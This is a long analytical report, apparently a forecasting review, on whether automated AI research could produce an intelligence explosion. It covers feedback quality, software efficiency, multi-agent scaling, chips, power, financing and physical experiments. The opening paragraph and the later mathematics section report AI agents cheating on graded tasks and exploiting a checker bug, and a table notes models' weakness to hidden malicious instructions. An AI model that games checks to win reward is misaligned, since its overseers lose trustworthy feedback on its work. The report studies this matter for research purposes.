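| 60% | 67% | 92% |

Even a low rate of cheating can therefore spoil much of the feedback on tasks that AI can barely do, which are the tasks it most needs to learn from. Training on passes obtained by cheating would also reward the cheating. Real graders would catch some of it, but agents may also cheat more on hard tasks, as they did in the conference experiment.

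### Mathematics and everything else

Mathematics has the best feedback of any field. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, and it works as well on a machine's proof that no person can follow as on a student's. Such checking helped AI prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. Developers can reward correct proofs and train the next model on them without having mathematicians grade each one.

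Even a correct proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended, or that the theorem is worth proving. A bug can also make an exact checker useless, as the agents at the simulated conference showed. But people can inspect and repair a small proof checker far more easily than they can find every fault in a test of good management.

Most fields have weaker feedback than mathematics. Software tests are quick, but they miss some of what maintainers care about. A medical treatment may need years of trials, and a company's strategy may succeed by luck. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can surpass people where answers are easy to check, but much weaker evidence that it can do so where they are hard to check.

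AI research lies between these extremes. An AI researcher can measure within hours or days whether a change reduces the compute needed to train a small model or makes the model better at predicting text. It takes much longer to find out whether the change makes a large model a better scientist. Self-improving AI might therefore keep getting more efficient after its developers lose reliable feedback on general ability. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency gains alone wouldn't be enough for a lasting explosion, because AI must also learn to do new tasks.

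### What existing records could show

AI companies could probably answer some of these questions from their training records, which should show how much of each model's data came from people, from AI rewriting human text, and from AI working on problems whose answers were checked. Combining those records with the published losses would show whether pretraining accelerated because companies found more human data or because they learned to generate data with AI.

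To test Davidson's ceiling, researchers could look at skills on which AI passed human experts at different times, such as competition mathematics and programming. For each skill, they would compare how much computing power and data AI needed for equal gains before and after it passed the experts. If the amount needed rose only once, that would support an equal handicap. If it kept rising as AI moved further ahead, and faster than it had below human level, the handicap would be growing. Researchers would have to express the gains in effective compute, because equal gains in a test score may not be equally difficult.

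The paradigm tax should also be detectable. Companies use internal methods that nobody outside has written about, so they could compare how well their models use these methods and published ones of similar difficulty. The comparison would be most informative across several generations of models.

Companies could test Reed's argument by checking their evaluation records to see which other skills improve whenever they add a batch of training environments. If training on code and mathematics now improves performance on unrelated work more than it did a year ago, AI will need less data from each profession. If almost all of the gains are in skills similar to those the new environments train, the slow accumulation of practice that Reed describes is more likely.

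Logs from reinforcement learning would help measure the quality of the feedback. Companies could have experts recheck a random sample of the answers their graders accepted, grouped by difficulty, and count how many were wrong or relied on a trick. For tasks too hard for the experts to check, companies could look at which accepted results later failed in use.

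## Do single systems meet a limit, and can many copies together pass it?

Even with good data and reliable feedback, a single AI system may reach a level it can't pass. Software can only become so efficient, today's neural networks may lack abilities that no amount of training can give them, and an AI that learned its concepts from people may be unable to form better ones. If one of these limits lies near human level, further progress will depend on what many copies can achieve together.

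### How efficient software can become

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who built Forethought's simulation, assume that software can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research. Each order of magnitude is a tenfold improvement, equal to about a year of AI progress at the recent pace.

Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations during a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10^28, or ten thousand times as many. If that AI is about as capable as a human expert, its training could become ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning. Both numbers are very uncertain, so they estimate that the gap is between a hundred and a million times.

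They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible, by guessing the gains from seven improvements.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of a given size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| More of that experience on the relevant subject | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from physical constraints, such as slow nerve signals | 3- to 100-fold |
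| Combining the genetic advantages of different people | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3- to 30-fold |
| Copies that share what they know without using language | 3- to 10-fold |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and the high guesses multiply to about 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden reduce the high figure to 10 orders because some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders from the comparison with people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders.

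Davidson and Houlden mean that the best possible software would produce a far more capable AI from the same 10^28 calculations. They don't mean that training could take 10^16 times fewer calculations, which would shrink the run to a trillion, or about a second of work for a phone.

The gain from more experience has the widest range and the weakest support. It relies on Chinchilla scaling, the rule of about 20 tokens (pieces of data) per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses. Davidson and Houlden count one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 pieces, so the brain has about 100,000 synapses per piece. If the rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain with much more experience could learn as much with about 30,000 times less computation.

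James Tillman, a researcher at the same organisation, doubts this in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Taken literally, the rule implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. His doubt seems justified, because the rule comes from transformers learning to predict text. Counting one piece of data per second is also arbitrary. If the brain took in a thousand per second, the same scaling formula would give a saving of a few hundredfold at most. Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may follow a different rule, but find it plausible that human lives are too short to make full use of so many synapses.

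Without this gain, the other six gains multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude. If the upper figure were reduced in the same proportion as before to account for overlap, the total would be about 5 to 12 orders instead of 6 to 16. The share of the simulation's draws with room for ten years of AI progress would fall from 60% to about 30%, but all of them would still have room for three years. Tillman's doubt therefore matters mainly for the more extreme forecast.

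The comparison with people is more reliable, because people already learn that efficiently, so we know it is possible. If nothing could learn more efficiently than a person, there would still be room for 2 to 6 years of progress. But past progress gives little support for the larger figures. Even the estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 is a gain of just over 4 orders of magnitude.

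### Are large neural networks enough?

Genewein and colleagues say there is fairly broad agreement that today's way of training AI isn't enough for AGI. The DeepMind report lists several abilities that this training may not produce.

| Missing ability | Why today's training may not supply it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning continually | The parameters stay fixed after training | Unsolved; agents rely on notes and stored files instead |
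| Remembering long projects | A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once | Partly solved through search, summaries and shared archives |
| Making reliable decisions in changing situations | Text describes actions but gives no practice in taking them | Better with practice in simulated tasks, but still a weakness |
| Avoiding invented facts | Training text doesn't mark which statements are guesses | Somewhat better |
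| Resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input | A good predictor adapts to whatever it reads | Somewhat better, but the weakness may be inherent |
| Acting sensibly under uncertainty | Models are poor at expressing what they don't know | Somewhat better |
| Learning to act from records of other people's actions | The records leave out what those people knew | Somewhat better |

The last problem can lead to what Genewein and colleagues call self-delusion. Suppose doctors prescribed a drug after seeing a blood test, and a model learns from their records, which omit the test. The model learns that patients who received the drug usually had the disease. When it prescribes the drug itself, it may treat its own decision as evidence that the patient has the disease.

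Genewein and colleagues give no measurements for these abilities, so it is hard to say how close AI is to having any of them. Some may matter less in practice than they seem. In 2026, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, although no model could take in the whole project at once or learn permanently from its mistakes. However, software has tests that reveal many errors, and most long projects lack such tests.

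By definition, an AGI would already have most of these abilities or be able to manage without them. If neural networks can't acquire them, that would probably delay or prevent AGI rather than stop progress just after it.

AI could still run into limits later. Every design restricts what a model can learn, and more computing power can't change that. The gains from letting a model think for longer also currently shrink quickly. But developers keep changing the design. Over the past year, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more. Whether neural networks are enough therefore depends partly on how fast human or AI researchers find the next additions.

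### The abstraction barrier

A more specific worry is that AI can't form fundamentally new concepts. It comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report. His own paper, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), is about consciousness. *The Abstraction Fallacy* argues that a chip doesn't compute by itself, because it contains only continuous quantities such as voltages. Someone has to decide which voltages count as 0, which count as 1 and what the resulting symbols mean. Lerchner calls this someone a "mapmaker" and thinks it must be an agent that has experiences. He concludes that computation can't create experience, because computation depends on such an agent.

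Genewein and colleagues extend the argument from experience to concepts. If only an experiencing agent can turn physical reality into symbols, an AI could recombine the concepts people have given it but never discover fundamentally new ones.

This extension is the weak step in the argument. Lerchner denies that computation can give an AI experiences, but allows that an AI can simulate the behaviour of something that has them. Finding a useful concept affects behaviour, because it leads to better predictions. An AI that simulated a great physicist well enough would write down the physicist's theories, whether or not it experienced anything. So one can accept Lerchner's view of consciousness and still reject the barrier.

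Lerchner's view wouldn't rule out consciousness in every machine. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which is partly critical of him, points out that he treats machine consciousness as an open question about physical construction.

A simpler version of the worry, which doesn't depend on consciousness, is that today's models have had little practice at extracting concepts from observation. They learn mostly from text whose writers already had concepts such as force and cause, which people extracted from observation over thousands of years. Experiments could test whether models can do the same.

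### Training an AI on the past

One such experiment would train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model that learns from as much text as usual, but whose training text includes only science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would reach general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test with a later starting point, which asks whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. He said that AI at the time clearly could not. Both claims are expert predictions rather than experimental results.

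The version of the test that starts before Newton is too hard, because no single person went from there to general relativity either. That took many scientists more than two centuries. A fairer test would require only one step, such as getting from Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's experiments to universal gravitation.

Hassabis's test requires a more realistic step, but an AI might pass it without forming any concept from raw data. Einstein relied on few new observations. He started from the long-known fact that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, and used a geometry that nineteenth-century mathematicians had developed. To test the abstraction barrier more directly, researchers could give an AI only measurements, such as tables of planetary positions. The AI would pass if it introduced a quantity that nobody had defined for it and used that quantity to predict new cases.

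Failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before Newton than a modern model needs, and the model might fail only because it had learned too little. Researchers could check this by training a second model on an equally small amount of text that includes the discovery. If the second model couldn't use the discovery even after reading about it, the first model's failure would be weak evidence about its ability to form concepts.

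Success would be more informative, provided the system hadn't been given the answer. Modern footnotes in old books could reveal it, and so could the researchers' questions. For example, asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time supplies most of Einstein's idea.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

AI's recent work in mathematics is the best available evidence that it can go beyond what people have taught it. The philosopher Margaret Boden divides creativity into three levels: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework, and creating a new framework. Genewein and colleagues think AI's achievements so far fall mostly in the lower two levels. These achievements include AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert commentators in 2016, and proofs of new theorems.

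The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a difficult case for this view. OpenAI released the AI-generated proof in October 2026, with a version for the Lean proof checker. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method can do it. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

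An AI that could only rearrange known methods would be unlikely to find a construction that was new to such an expert. The proof is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't go beyond the ideas in its training data. It doesn't clearly reach Boden's highest level, because people had already stated the conjecture and defined its terms. It might still turn out to have reached that level if the construction becomes the basis of a new area of mathematics or solves problems that seemed unrelated. Definitions that an AI proposed and mathematicians found useful would be even better evidence.

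Mathematics can't show whether AI can draw concepts from raw observation, because mathematical problems already come in symbols. A physicist studying falling bodies, by contrast, has to decide what to measure, which differences to ignore and which quantities to name. AlphaZero can't show this either, because although it learned without human ideas about good play, its developers gave it the board and the rules in exact form.

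Even a real abstraction barrier might not prevent ASI. The DeepMind definition requires a system to outperform large groups of experts, and most expert work uses existing concepts. An AI could meet much of this definition by applying all existing concepts faster and more thoroughly than any organisation, without inventing the next theory of physics.

### What is lost when copies work together

If individual systems did stop improving, companies could still run more of them. How much this would help depends on the parallelisation penalty, λ. At Forethought's value of 0.6, ten times as many copies do about four times as much research, and a million copies do about 4,000 times as much as one. At λ = 0.3, a million copies do only about 63 times as much. Research grows more slowly than the number of copies because they repeat each other's work, wait for each other and spend time communicating.

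In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) measured some of these losses. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. The copies communicate through a message board, and training rewards all of them for the group's result.

Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If every agent had talked to every other at the same cost per connection, a group of nine would have spent 96% of its time coordinating. The groups avoided this by forming hierarchies. If n agents communicate only along a chain of command and each connection takes up a fraction c of an agent's time, the share of time spent on coordination is:

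2c(n − 1)/n

This share never exceeds 2c, however large the group becomes. If the pattern held for much larger groups, coordination alone wouldn't stop them from growing, but Zarov and colleagues tested at most nine agents.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations may need fewer layers than human ones, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. The groups in *Avalon-M1* moved in the other direction, with leading roles in software projects rising from about 1% to 11% of hires during training. But the agents could exchange only written messages and files, so copies that shared information more directly might organise themselves differently.

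The amount of code that the groups wrote grew more slowly than the number of specialists. Zarov and colleagues fitted the following exponents, which resemble λ:

| Type of task | Exponent | Code written by eight specialists, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| All long tasks | 0.41 | 2.3 times |
| Tasks with a fixed answer or specification | 0.31 | 1.9 times |
| Open-ended tasks | 0.66 | 3.9 times |

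The exponents overstate the losses because they leave out the chief executive. Going from one specialist to eight takes the whole group from two agents to nine, so output would have risen only 4.5-fold even with no losses. Output on open-ended tasks rose 3.9-fold, which is fairly close. AI research is more open-ended than copying an existing program, so the result is encouraging for people who expect large groups of AI researchers to be useful.

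These differences could decide whether progress accelerates. Forethought's median assumptions give an r of 1.2. If ideas became harder to find at the same rate but λ were 0.41, r would be about 0.8 and progress would slow down. If λ were 0.66, r would be about 1.3. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, so these exponents aren't reliable estimates of λ for AI research.

### Where groups help and where they hurt

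The type of task matters at least as much as the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, using models from 2025. The table shows the difference in average success rate between a single agent and the best and worst kinds of group.

| Task | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
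|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read regulations while another studies a company's accounts. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before it. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object in three steps. Groups gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, and wasted effort on messages about information that was already easy to see.

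Kim and colleagues kept the total computing budget about equal, so each agent in a group could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. Their results show when it helps to divide a fixed amount of work among several agents. A company with spare chips would face a different choice, because it could add agents without reducing the number of steps the others can take.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that going from one agent to sixteen raised a small model's success rate from 38% to 65% on web research and from 24% to 56% on FATE-M, a set of formal algebra problems. Each added agent brought more computing power. The agents shared their findings, so they repeated less of each other's work. On web research, eight agents together took only 5.4 times as many steps as one.

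Adding agents can also make results worse even when the budget isn't fixed. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance typically rises at first and then falls as a group grows. In abstract algebra and formal logic, the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older open model, fell by 27% when the group grew from one agent to eight. The drop seems to have come from conflicts between the agents' chains of reasoning.

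Training can remove some of these losses. The model that Zarov and colleagues trained to work in their organisation improved on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while the scores of two other models put into the same organisation without that training fell on 12 of 16. So experiments with untrained groups probably underestimate what future groups could do.

### Would a group be smarter or only faster?

Eight specialists raised the *Avalon-M1* model's score on a test of olympiad-level mathematical proofs from 24% to 39%. Across the benchmarks, however, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole group achieved about four fifths of the gain, so much of the benefit came from extra thinking rather than teamwork. The single agent took roughly three times as long, so groups would still be valuable in AI research, where speed matters. But this result gives little support to the idea that a group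 can solve problems that none of its members could solve with enough time.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. It takes its name from the finding that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull as a group. The basic problem appears in a standard formula from statistics. If N agents vote on an answer and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), they are worth this many independent voters:

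N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, ten agents count as about five independent voters, a thousand count as 9.9, and no number of agents counts as more than ten. Shared mistakes matter most on problems where nobody can easily check the result, and less where a reliable checker exists, because then only one agent has to find the right answer.

A group might therefore get past some limits on its members but not others. If one agent lacks time, memory or knowledge, others can share the work and leave notes, tools and proofs for their successors. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which made people far more capable over recent history although their genes changed slowly. But if no copy can draw a new concept from observation, a million copies together may be unable to either. Groups of differently trained models would have a better chance, as would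 groups that included people, but today's specialized AI agents usually differ only in their instructions.

The largest known example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Zarov and colleagues note that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced the final proof. This shows that very large groups can do important work, but it doesn't show how much the agents gained from working together. To measure that, OpenAI could give the same problem and the same total computing power to one agent and to 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate.

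### What a scaling law for groups would have to predict

Developers can often predict how much a model will improve when they train it with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues want a similar law for groups of agents. It would have to predict how results change with the number of agents, the computing power each one gets, how they are organised and the type of task. It should also show whether a company would gain more by using the same computing power for a larger model, or to let one agent think for longer, instead of running a group.

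The model that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results picks the best form of organisation in 87% of cases that weren't used to fit it, but explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. It is therefore more useful for choosing how to organise a group than for predicting how well the group will do.

Extrapolation is the bigger difficulty. *Avalon-M1* covers up to eight specialists and the substrate experiments up to 128 agents, while a company with AGI might run millions. If the exponents from *Avalon-M1* held at that scale, a million specialists would produce about 70 times as much as one on tasks with a fixed specification and about 9,000 times as much on open-ended ones. An experiment with eight specialists can't show whether output would level off long before that.

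Researchers would need to run the same tasks with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and repeat the tests as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. More capable models might therefore gain less from working in groups on today's tasks but more on harder ones. To test whether groups can pass a limit on single systems, researchers would have to count the problems that a group solves but no single agent solves with the same total computing power.

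## Chips, energy, money, physical experiments and political restraint

A company needs chips to run copies of an AI, however well those copies work together. If better software can't sustain rapid progress by itself, further progress will depend on more and better chips. These require factories, electricity, money and physical experiments, all of which take longer to supply than new code. Governments, investors and local residents would also have more chances to slow AI down, because they can restrict or withhold some of these inputs.

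### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better software. It could also do the research behind better chips, at companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which makes them. Finally, it could control robots that build more chips and the factories and mines needed to produce them. Each improvement allows more or better AI to work on the next one.

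| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate progress | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many more to make enough chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 |

AI will probably take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because the experiments are physical and much of the knowledge sits within other companies, where experts pass it on to apprentices. Automating chip production also requires capable robots, and robots have been slow to improve.

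The slowest loop is the one most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so even a small improvement in the robots would make each doubling faster than the last. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop, but so far innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. They describe these estimates, which leave out regulation and war, as very rough.

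Even an excellent chip design takes time to raise total computing power. Production can start within weeks, but at recent growth rates it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If the new chips were twice as fast as the old ones, total computing power would triple in that year instead of doubling, so it would end the year only 50% higher than with the old design.

An intelligence explosion that relied on new factories could start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and become extremely fast only later, as AI shortened the hardware delays. Or software might quickly improve about a thousandfold, then stall until hardware caught up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think people have paid too little attention to these two scenarios, in which AI far above human level arrives only after a long industrial expansion. In a third scenario, the software explosion is large enough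 to produce technology that shortens the hardware delays before progress has slowed much.

They find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as now. Part of their evidence is that fruit fly populations, and so the number of fly brains, can double within days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, so this is weak evidence about the decades that matter here.

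### How long computing power can keep growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which has figures up to November 2026. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so spending has to rise by about 68% a year to sustain 2.5-fold growth.

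The largest training runs have grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. That can't continue indefinitely if the supply of chips grows only half as fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the latest sales, they would reach that share in three.

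After that, these companies could grow no faster than the whole chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year. With chips improving by 49% a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Spending that much would be possible only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

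Computing power would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly, though. The table shows how the total stock of computing power would change, assuming that sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year until the slowdown and that no chips wear out.

| Years later | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Spending stays flat, chips keep improving | Spending stays flat, chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
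| 1 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 6.3 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 39 times | 8.2 times | 3.4 times |

Even if investment stopped growing the year AGI arrived, its developers could have about eight times as many AIs running four years later without better software. Four years of growth at today's rate would give them 39 times as many.

Electricity is closer to limiting AI computing in some places than in others. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months, while the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Together, these trends imply that the largest sites get about 43% more computing from each unit of electricity every year, but their demand for electricity still more than doubles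 annually.

The largest data centres now use about a gigawatt of power. If their growth continued at the current rate, the largest would use 10 gigawatts in just under three years and 100 gigawatts in five and a half. The whole United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average, so this trend will almost certainly end by the early 2030s. Companies could still spread their chips over many sites, but they would need new power stations, and building a gigawatt data centre alone takes about two years.

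Epoch AI expects the trends in computing power and electricity to continue until about 2030, and Genewein and colleagues think another thousandfold rise in effective compute by then is credible, given the investment in energy and data centres. If AGI arrives before 2030, its developers' supply of hardware will probably grow fast for the first few years. Developers who reach AGI in the late 2030s may have to rely much more on software.

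### Who pays for the chips

So far, money has been easier to find than many people expected. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). But EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to higher component prices, so spending can overstate how much computing power companies are adding.

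With outside financing, a company can buy far more than it could afford from its own income. Anthropic, for example, announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres, and Google provides similar support for it.

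The largest part of the Broadcom-supported chip debt pays 5.75% interest, while the part without that support pays 8.5%. Investors will therefore take some risk on Anthropic alone, but at a higher interest rate. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown more than fivefold, to over $47 billion a year by May 2026.

That conclusion seems right for the next year or two, but weaker for the longer run. The lenders feel safe because large companies back the debt, but those companies increasingly depend on AI themselves. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss payments just as its backers' income shrank. Investment by five of the largest spenders was also on track to exceed the cash their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to fund further growth in spending from savings, borrowing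 or new income.

A crash wouldn't necessarily undo the progress, because a temporary overvaluation can leave a permanent gain, Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*. In his model, AI equipment shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a large share of it. Their savings lower interest rates, which makes it cheaper to finance more equipment. An economy with little AI equipment can't reach the point where this cycle sustains itself if investors price everything correctly. A bubble can push it there, though presumably not if it bursts too early.

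Money also can't buy chips and memory that haven't been made yet. On a personal blog, Alderson suggests that shortages of power, memory, chips and construction workers cause most data centre delays, rather than nervous investors. As evidence, he notes that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. If he is right, some of the extra spending will go to higher prices until suppliers build more factories.

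### Memory and the links between chips

A company may be unable to use all the computing power of its chips, because they sit idle while they wait for data from memory or results from other chips. Stanford University course material on AI computing says that, as a general rule, usable computing power grows only as fast as the slowest-growing component. It lists yearly growth of 28% for memory bandwidth (the speed at which chips can read from memory) and 35% for the connections between chips. These rates are best treated as illustrations, because the same list has energy limiting growth in the total supply of computing power to 15% a year, far below the growth that Epoch AI measures.

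Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, can do about 1,000 trillion calculations a second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes from memory in that time, or about 300 calculations for every byte. To write one token, it has to read all the model parameters in use, and it does about two calculations with each. If each parameter takes up two bytes, a single request needs only about one calculation per byte, which uses about a third of one per cent of the chip's calculating power. The chip has to work on about 300 requests at once to use all of it.

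Slow memory makes it cheaper to run many slow AIs than a few fast ones. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters that take up one byte each. One H100 could read them all 67 times a second, so a copy that had to read them all for each token could write at most 67 tokens a second. Eight chips that shared the parameters could write up to about 540 if they exchanged results instantly. Slow memory is therefore a problem for Forethought's assumption that AI researchers will think 30 times as fast as people, but much less of a problem for its assumption about how many there will be.

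The fastest forecasts depend on shorter training runs, but slow connections between chips limit how far a company can shorten them by adding chips. Suppose each step of a training run takes 1,000 seconds of computing on one chip, which can be divided among many chips, plus one second for the chips to exchange results. A thousand chips need 2 seconds per step, and ten thousand need 1.1, so ten times the hardware makes training only 1.8 times as fast. Developers can have chips do some of the computing while they exchange results, and AI may well find better ways to do this.

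### From revenue to further progress

If AI earns enough, it can pay for its own expansion. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this loop. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. Some of the computing power trains AI that can do more kinds of work, and the rest runs that AI as digital workers. These workers raise economic output, part of which is reinvested. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest to make people as well off as possible over their lifetimes.

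In GATE, the economy can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of all tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50–70% of them. Potlogea and Ho (2025) say in *AI and explosive growth redux* that such early effects surprised them. The effects come early mainly because companies can multiply AI workers far faster than the human population can grow. The remaining human tasks hold the economy back less than one might expect, even though GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.61, the same as Tadepalli's central value.

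Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to slow growth in the model: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that AI can ever do more than 30% of tasks, and people can't move from automated work to other work. With all three, growth was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

But GATE's most easily checked prediction is far off. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, while the five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on equipment and buildings that year, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Two of the frictions lower the planner's investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They see it partly as a sign that the world invests too little, but acknowledge that investors may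 know something the model leaves out.

GATE leaves out robots and other equipment by assuming that digital workers can do every job without them. A limitation that matters more for progress after AGI is that spending on training stops once AI can do every human task, because the main reason to train AI in GATE is to automate more of those tasks. GATE can therefore help answer whether AGI could pay for a huge supply of chips, but not whether those chips would lead to ASI.

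*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on research itself. Its model has two channels. In the technological channel, an advance in one field of research helps the others. For example, better software speeds up chip design. In the economic channel, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two channels together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

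Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the research effort brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. That is below the threshold of 1, so software improvements alone would not sustain an explosion. But if the same AI researchers also brought 0.3 doublings of chip performance, the company could run about 2.1 (2^1.1) times as many of them, and progress would accelerate. An explosion is therefore still a serious possibility if r for software is slightly below 1, though it would be slower.

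In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, leads to infinite growth within six years. This suggests that the feedback loops would be strong enough to keep accelerating until some limit stopped them. The researchers also find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI learns new tasks fast enough, but that condition is difficult to meet. Six years is only enough time to build about three successive generations of gigawatt data centres, so AI profits from one generation would have few chances to pay for the next.

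### Experiments at physical speed

Better chips also require physical experiments that computers can't speed up. A silicon wafer spends roughly three months in a modern factory before anyone can test the finished chips. In biology, human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Engineers can speed up some tests, for instance by heating a component so it ages faster, but they first have to know how heat changes the way it fails.

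More intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, and more money can pay for running them side by side. Suppose a chemist wants to find the right setting among a million possible ones, and each test shows whether the setting is too high or too low. Testing one setting at a time takes 20 rounds. With 9 tests per round it takes 6 rounds, with 99 it takes 3, and with 999 it takes 2. If a round lasts a month, having enough equipment for 99 tests at once shortens the search from 20 months to 3, but no amount of equipment can shorten it to less than one month.

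Choosing experiments better has the same limit. Even if the skill that AI showed in *TasteVal* carried over from AI research to chemistry, it would eliminate only unnecessary experiments, and the remaining ones would still take as long as their reactions take.

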